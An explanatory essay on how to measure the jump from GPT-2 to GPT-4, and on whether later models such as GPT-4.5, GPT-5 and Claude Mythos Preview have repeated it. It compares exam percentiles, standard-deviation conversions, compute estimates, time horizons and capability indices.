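Murati compares GPT-3 to a younger child than Aschenbrenner does GPT-2. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 equals roughly 15 years of growing up in Murati's comparison, 9 in Aschenbrenner's and 4 in Altman's.

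### Why a model has no single age

A child's school age is informative because most children learn things in a similar order. A child who can do fractions can almost certainly add. Models learn in a different order. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that accept images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six kinds of task. GPT-5.3 got every mathematics question in the comparison right, but all the models scored close to chance on mental rotation, which requires telling a turned shape from its mirror image. Even within mathematics, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

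The gap can be very wide. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of a set of visual tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. These tasks use pictures, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't process, so they probably exaggerate the problem for a jump between language models.

But text-only tests give conflicting ages too. Psychologists use short stories to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without opening it, and the child has to work out what Sam thinks is inside. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 11 models 40 new tasks of this kind. To solve a task, a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly across eight versions of the story. GPT-2 solved none, GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved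 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

On other tests of theory of mind, GPT-4 seems to perform about as well as adults. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, it performed at or above the human level on false beliefs, though it struggled to detect faux pas. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 beat adults on questions that nest six mental states.

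The ages also depend on the scoring. In an earlier version of his study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski matched the first GPT-3 to children of three and a half and a later version to six-year-olds. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) repeats an early result that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the tasks, the level of a nine-year-old. After criticism from reviewers, Kosinski made the tasks stricter, and the same model solved only 20%. Much of that fall could come from all-or-nothing scoring, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each prompt correctly gets all 16 right only 19% of the time.

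School levels also end at the PhD. Aschenbrenner's second jump already reaches experts with PhDs, so no school level could describe a third jump of the same size. A PhD also describes depth in one field, whereas a school grade describes most of what a child can do.

### Exam percentiles

Exams allow a numerical comparison with humans because thousands of people have taken them. The percentiles below, from OpenAI, give the approximate share of human candidates that each model outscored. GPT-4's are for the version without image input, since GPT-3.5 could not accept images.

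| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 10th | 90th | 80 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 83rd | 43 |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 37 |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 33 |
| SAT mathematics | 70th | 89th | 19 |
| SAT reading and writing | 87th | 93rd | 6 |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th | 0 |

The same two models are 80 percentile points apart on one exam and tied on another. OpenAI's results don't include GPT-2, and adding it wouldn't help much, because it would probably get the lowest possible score on nearly every exam. Exam percentiles therefore can't measure the whole jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

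A percentile also depends on who else took the exam. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) projected that GPT-4 would earn 77 of 360 marks on India's JEE Advanced, an engineering entrance exam, which would still put it around the 80th to 90th percentile. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points on a university exam, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3.5, but this only matched the average student.

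#### The dispute over the bar exam

The bar exam has no official percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. He recalculated both models' percentiles against other groups of test-takers.

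| Compared with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | 15th |

(His abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the comparison with those who passed.)

Martínez also doubts the essay scores, because the researchers who graded the essays had no official rubric and didn't report any training as bar examiners. Prompting also affected GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half, which was at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates with a bare prompt and the 87th with a carefully designed one.

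The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He is more convincing on the percentile, since people who mostly failed last time are a poor standard for "human level". He doesn't dispute that GPT-4 improved enormously, or that it probably passed. Its score of 298 was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so it would have failed only if the essay grades were badly wrong.

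### From percentiles to standard deviations

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures the gap in standard deviations (SDs), a common measure of how spread out scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, going from the 50th percentile to the 84th is a gain of one SD, and so is going from the 84th to the 98th, although the first gain is 34 percentile points and the second is 14.

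Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by Redwood Research, compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by converting their exam percentiles into standard deviations (SDs) among human test-takers. On the LSAT, GPT-3.5's 40th percentile is about 0.25 SDs below the average and GPT-4's 83rd is 0.95 above it, a gap of 1.2 SDs. The gap is 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on GRE quantitative, 1.4 on GRE verbal and 1.9 on Advanced Placement calculus. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute, and concludes that one OOM corresponds to around 1 SD, "with big error bars". OpenAI's reasoning models also improved by about 1 SD at each step from o1-preview to o1 to o3 on competitive programming and competition mathematics, with roughly ten times as much compute each time.

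The same method gives 0 SDs for GRE writing and 2.6 for the bar exam. Martínez's correction barely changes the bar exam figure. Both models rank lower against first-time candidates, who are a stronger group, but the distance from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd is still 2.4 SDs.

Even so, the same gap in scores is more SDs in a group whose scores are more tightly bunched. The two models' bar exam scores differ by 85 points. Martínez's figures imply an SD of about 35 points among first-time candidates, but only about 24 among those who passed, because the low scorers are gone. The gap is therefore 2.4 SDs in the first group and 3.5 in the second. This matters for Greenblatt's estimate because he takes SDs from exams with a broad range of candidates and applies them to professions, whose members have already been through many rounds of selection. He acknowledges the mismatch but doesn't think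 it makes a large difference compared with his other sources of error.

### What six orders of magnitude would buy

Greenblatt wanted to convert orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute into standard deviations (SDs) for a forecast. He guesses that AI able to fully automate AI research would add about six OOMs in its first year, slightly more than the central estimate for GPT-2 to GPT-4. At his rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, that is 7.2 SDs. He also assumes that each OOM triples the number of copies of the model and makes them run 1.25 times as fast, so the SDs are only part of the gain.

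He also considers an alternative based on rank, in which each OOM improves a model's rank within a profession 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th best. Six OOMs would improve the rank 64-million-fold, or by almost eight orders of magnitude. Ranks beyond first place require imagining a larger population, so a model ranked ten times better than the best person would be the best on ten Earths.

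The two rules diverge because an SD is worth more places in the ranking near the top. In a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, the ranks are:

| SDs above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank from the last SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | 317,000 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 46,000 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17-fold |
| 4 | 63 | 43-fold |

Suppose a model starts at about the level of the 100th-best researcher, roughly 1 SD below the best. By the SD rule, six OOMs take it about 6 SDs beyond the best human. By the rank rule, they make it as good as the best researcher from roughly a million Earths, which is only about 2 SDs beyond the best human. Greenblatt prefers SDs overall. He thinks the rank rule may be more accurate around the top of the human range, which AI has historically taken longer to cross than the SD rule would predict. Above that range, he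 thinks the rank rule may predict progress that is too slow. In Go, for example, he expects the best program anyone could now build to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

Other evidence suggests many more SDs per OOM. A brain one SD (12%) larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. About 20 such increases make a brain ten times as large, so if compute is proportional to brain size, one OOM of compute corresponds to 6 SDs. If compute instead grows with the square of size, as it does when developers enlarge a model and its training data together, one OOM corresponds to 3 SDs.

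For Go, Greenblatt uses AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. That suggests about 4 SDs per OOM, though he adds that real progress through the human range was slower.

| Basis | SDs per OOM | SDs over six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2 to 3 |
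| AP calculus, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 8 to 11 |
| Greenblatt's working figure | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Go | 2 to 4 | 12 to 24 |
| Brain size | 2 to 6 | 12 to 36 |

Greenblatt sensibly gives the brain comparison fairly little weight, since it extrapolates a correlation among brains of slightly different sizes to a tenfold difference. Without it, the estimates still range from 2 to 24 SDs. Two SDs is the distance from an average professional to one in the top 2 or 3%. A gap of 24 SDs has no human equivalent, since Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends 7 to 9 SDs above the median.

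The conversion has the same problem at the low end of the scale. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the 5.5 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 come to 6.6 SDs. If GPT-4 is 1 SD above the average exam candidate, GPT-2 is 5.6 SDs below. On a bell curve, about one person in 100 million scores that low. Nobody has tested candidates that weak, so the figure only extrapolates the curve beyond the people whose scores define it.

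### What the human yardstick is good for

A law firm deciding whether to give work to a model wants to know if the model is better than its junior lawyers, and it can't learn that from FLOP or prediction loss. Comparing a model with a named group of people in one field is probably the most useful measure available. Exam scores also come from boards that have no stake in how AI companies look.

The firm still has to choose the right exam and the right people. GPT-4 beat most July candidates on the bar exam as a whole but only 15% of successful candidates on the essays, which are closer to lawyers' daily work. Exam scores also mean less for a model than for a person. Martínez points out that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because it has absorbed so much text in training. The New Atlantis objects more broadly that Aschenbrenner narrows general intelligence to success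 on exams and similar metrics.

Greenblatt suggests another way to use people as reference points, which is to measure progress by the gap between a median employee at an AI company and its best researchers. If AI takes two years to cross that gap, five more years of progress at the same pace would add two and a half gaps of the same size. This avoids converting compute into SDs, but it assumes that equal periods of progress bring equal gains in ability. It also can't measure the original jump, because GPT-2 was far below the median employee.

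## Have later models repeated the jump?

Within three years of GPT-4's release, AI had repeated the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump in the length of tasks that models can complete. It has probably covered less than half the distance in raw training compute. OpenAI's version numbers don't settle the question, because GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

### GPT-4.5 as half a step

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, counts as half a step by OpenAI's old convention if, as Karpathy said, it had ten times GPT-4's compute. In Kantrowitz's *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also puts the model at "that next order of magnitude". But he was counting efficiency improvements along with compute, and so may have meant effective compute.

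Epoch AI's data support two different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Its table of large models lists 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure inferred from test scores and only three times that of GPT-4. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4. The middle of both ranges gives about 13 times.

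The hardware is better evidence here, because a compute figure inferred from scores can't show what the extra compute achieved.

GPT-4.5 had a lukewarm reception. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model "a nothing burger". OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and deleted the line within hours. The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) show why people were unsure what to make of the model.

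| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (a small reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, but a much smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason beat GPT-4.5 on three of them. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o.

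Neither GPT-4o nor o3-mini is the right baseline for judging half a generation, because GPT-4o was already well ahead of the original GPT-4 and o3-mini benefited from a new training method. Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* recommends comparing models from the same developer to isolate the effect of scale. Its example is xAI's Grok 3, which used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 and was far better than it, but was only somewhat better than the best models from other companies.

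GPT-4.5 looks much like half a step up from the original GPT-4. OpenAI (2025) reported in the model's system card that METR put its time horizon at around 30 minutes. That is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on a log scale, and GPT-4.5 is 47% of the way on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. METR's figure comes from quick tests of an early version, so the close agreement is partly luck. But tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* reached a similar conclusion by extrapolating from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes. It found that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as expected from ten times GPT-4's compute, or better.

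Karpathy also remembered that clear examples of GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5 had been hard to find two years earlier. He wrote that everything was again "a little bit better" with GPT-4.5. If half a generation always feels like this, the disappointment is weak evidence of whether progress had slowed.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute

GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier generations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

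Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024 they learned to train models to reason, and tripling post-training compute began to help at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch estimates that the new techniques could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result after cutting pretraining to $20 million, without spending more on post-training. These figures are rough, and the reduction in pretraining varies from test to test.

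OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because the experiments are slower on large models and Anthropic's models were already better at coding. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, took o1's lead over GPT-4.5 on most problems as a sign that pretraining was no longer the best use of compute.

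The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 also provides a basis for comparing GPT-5 with a traditional generation. If ten times the compute brought a gain of 0.49 on the capability scale, a hundred times should bring about 0.98. GPT-5 gained 1.05 over GPT-4, so it improved about as much as a traditional generation would have, without the traditional increase in compute. This estimate assumes that the second factor of ten would have helped as much as the first, and it doesn't separate the effect of compute from any part of GPT-4.5's gain that came from better methods.

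#### Who decides what counts as a generation?

Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that GPT-4.5 was originally meant to be GPT-5 but never showed the across-the-board improvement the company wanted. Chen said the name matched the model's place on the compute trend. Both accounts could be true if 4.5 fitted the compute but OpenAI would have called a more impressive model GPT-5.

Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, repeats a rumour that OpenAI also considered o1 and o3 for the name GPT-5, and thinks o1 deserved it most. If OpenAI chooses the number after seeing the results, it can withhold the number from models that improve too little, so GPT-5's scores can't show that each generation reliably brings a large improvement.

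### Was GPT-5 a small step?

In August 2025, New Scientist ran a headline saying that GPT-5's "modest gains" suggested AI progress was slowing down. The article claimed that, on many tests, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. For *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Obsolete asked the New Scientist writer, Alex Wilkins, which tests he meant. He named MMLU and HumanEval, but acknowledged that models released years apart are hard to compare. Scores on both tests are capped at 100%, so GPT-5 could improve on GPT-4 by at most 14 points on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval.

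Epoch AI compared the two jumps using a different set of tests for each. It chose tests that AI researchers cited widely in the years between the earlier and later models and that the earlier model did badly on. It found dramatic improvements both times. Scores collected by Obsolete show how much the results depend on the choice of test.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
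| MMLU | GPT-3, 44% | GPT-4, 86% | 42 |
| HumanEval | GPT-3, 0% | GPT-4, 67% | 67 |
| HumanEval | GPT-4, 67% | GPT-5, 93% | 26 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4 Turbo, 2.8% | GPT-5, 65% | 62 |
| Difficult mathematics problems | GPT-4o, 9.3% | GPT-5 Pro, 97% | 87 |

The last two rows use later versions of GPT-4, which makes the gains look smaller. The last row also uses a more expensive version of GPT-5, which makes its gain look larger.

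Epoch's method avoids the ceiling that misled New Scientist, but it favours large gains, because any test that starts near zero and that developers work on for two years is likely to show a gain of 50 points or more. The comparison is good evidence against stagnation, since the gains would have been small if progress had stopped, but poor evidence that the jumps were equal. Epoch calls its approach naive and the choice of tests subjective, and says an objective comparison would need a far more thorough statistical analysis.

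Measured by time horizon, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 seemed slightly larger than the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but progress was, if anything, a little faster over the second. The horizon rose 36-fold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, doubling every 6.6 months, and 25-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, doubling every 6.2 months.

Wildeford called GPT-5 an incremental step but also thought it was exactly on trend. Before its release, his forecasting model had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. He was comparing GPT-5 with the best models already available, several of which were much better than GPT-4.

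### Did the models in between hide the distance?

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the disappointment to more frequent releases. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index fit this explanation well.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points below GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 24 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 13 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7 |
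| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | |

Someone who had used only GPT-4 would have gained 24 points by switching to GPT-5, while someone already using o3 would have gained 3.

Frequent releases can't be the whole explanation, though. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, came out less than four months before GPT-4, and GPT-4 still astonished people. Obsolete points out that GPT-3.5 was nearly a year old by the time most people first used it in ChatGPT, so the public saw more than four months of progress between the two releases.

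GPT-4 was also unusually far ahead of its competitors. It led Epoch's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and models typically kept it for about seven weeks. A developer with a year's lead can surprise people more than one with a seven-week lead, even if the field as a whole is moving faster.

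How impressed people are also depends on the kind of improvement. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, whereas much of the later progress was in advanced mathematics and programming, which few users can judge. Wildeford compares typical voters on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, to drinkers who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. People's impressions are a bad measure of a jump's size because they depend on what people used last and what they ask for.

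### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner predicted a second jump by the end of 2027, with raw compute growing by half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that some 2025 models used more compute than this trend predicts and others used less.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | His line at that date | Difference in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, from scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | −0.5 |
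| GPT-4.5, from hardware | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | −0.2 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 | at least −0.7 |

His forecast was for the largest training runs, so Grok 3 was enough to keep it on track in early 2025. His investment forecast also held up. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $320 billion of capital spending that year, though not all of it for AI, and his trend implies about $300 billion of AI investment. The largest known training clusters were smaller than his trend implies, with 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of about 300,000.

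By late 2026, models' abilities had grown much faster than Anthropic's use of compute would suggest. By Kaplan's figures, most of the company's 2026 models were well below the line, yet some advanced the frontier. Aschenbrenner expected raw compute to contribute at least as much as better methods. If his second jump arrives on time but with a very different mix of inputs, he will have predicted the result correctly, but that won't show that repeating the inputs repeats the jump.

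The result is hard to score. Models have clearly passed the level of a typical PhD in parts of mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem is one of seven that each have a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

The results are different for ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

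Aschenbrenner predicted AI systems that outperform PhDs in their own fields and can fully do an AI researcher's job, and he treated these as roughly one level of ability. Systems now outperform PhDs in some fields but probably can't yet fully do an AI researcher's job. His prediction has a year left, though, and Epoch's tasks cover only one organisation's kind of research.

### Where a second jump has happened

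For the full distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the answer depends on the yardstick.

| Yardstick | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Since GPT-4 | Same size again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 3.7 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs (Grok 3) | No |
| Effective compute | 3.9 to 7.6 OOMs | about 4.4 OOMs, at 15-fold a year | Possibly |
| Time horizon, by ratio | about 130-fold | about 130-fold (Claude Opus 4.6) | Yes |
| Time horizon, by difference | 5 minutes | 12 hours | Yes, many times over |
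| Combined test scores | GPT-2 has no score | more than 1 unit | No answer |
| Prediction loss | GPT-2 has no comparable figure | a fall of 0.15 | No answer |

Repeating the jump in raw compute would take a training run of about 10^29 FLOP. Some companies may have done larger runs than Grok 3's without disclosing them, but one 200 times as large is very unlikely. For effective compute, the growth rate of 15-fold a year is Redwood Research's estimate, and the range for the first jump is too wide for a firm answer. The "yes" for time horizons is also uncertain, because the error ranges for GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 are wide.

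The answer is clearer for a smaller unit. Later models have made larger gains in combined scores than GPT-4 made over GPT-3, and larger reductions in loss than GPT-4 made over GPT-3.5.

### Claude Mythos Preview, measured in months

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, analysts mostly described the improvement as a number of months of ordinary progress. Few outsiders could test the model because Anthropic restricted access over its hacking ability. But Anthropic charted the model's AECI score against the earlier trend, so analysts could convert the gain in points into time by dividing it by the trend's yearly rate.

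Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153, and Mythos Preview, released two months later, scored roughly 161. A gain of 8 points would have taken about six months at the old rate of 15.7 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about four months early by this calculation, though other calculations give different answers.

| Basis | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Gain over Opus 4.6, read from Anthropic's chart | 4 |
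| 5.8 points above a trend line rising 13.6 points a year | 5 |
| Anthropic's steepest estimate, 4.28 times the old rate for two months | 7 |
| Exploiting software flaws only | 7 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), which found a much less certain gain in *finding* flaws. Even so, the estimates of four to seven months agree more closely than most attempts to measure a jump, because they cover a short period during which everyone can use nearly the same trend.

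They were much less useful for predicting what would come next. Anthropic's estimates of the new rate of progress ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times the old one, depending on whether the new trend began with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only one point above the old trend line. Mythos was also thought to belong to a new, larger class of model, so part of its lead could have been a one-time gain from size. METR later estimated that AECI progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which supports the low end of Anthropic's range.

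### Could years replace jumps?

Greenblatt uses "years of progress" as an alternative to orders of magnitude. His median guess is that fully automating AI research would bring five years of progress in the first year, where an ordinary year means about 15 times more effective compute, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. This unit has advantages over the jump because it is smaller, it doesn't depend on what OpenAI calls its models, and people can picture a year of progress by remembering the last one.

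He defines a year of progress as what the field would have achieved in a year if its staff and computing power had kept growing at the usual rate. Five such years therefore contain more progress than five years with today's staff and chips.

A year is a poor unit of AI progress because the rate of progress varies. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. The 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take four years to cover at the slower rate and 1.7 at the faster one, and it actually took 2.4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that time horizons accelerated in 2024, but by 40%, compared with 90% for the index, so the amount of progress in a year also depends on the measure.

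Converting compute into years has the same problem. *AI progress is about to speed up* equates a tenfold increase in compute with about 17 months of better methods, assuming that efficiency doubles every five months. With the older estimate of 8.4 months per doubling, the same increase equals 28 months.

Greenblatt deals with this by correcting for acceleration. Suppose AI goes from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers during 2027, while progress is running at three times the ordinary rate. That gap equals three years of progress at the ordinary rate. Five more years at the ordinary rate would then add 1.7 such gaps, but a forecaster who left out the correction would expect five.

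To apply this method, a forecaster needs some other measure of progress to tell how much faster than usual progress was. If that measure is ECI, the forecast might as well be in ECI points. Without such a measure, the method can't detect a slowdown, because any four years of progress would count as equal to the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump.
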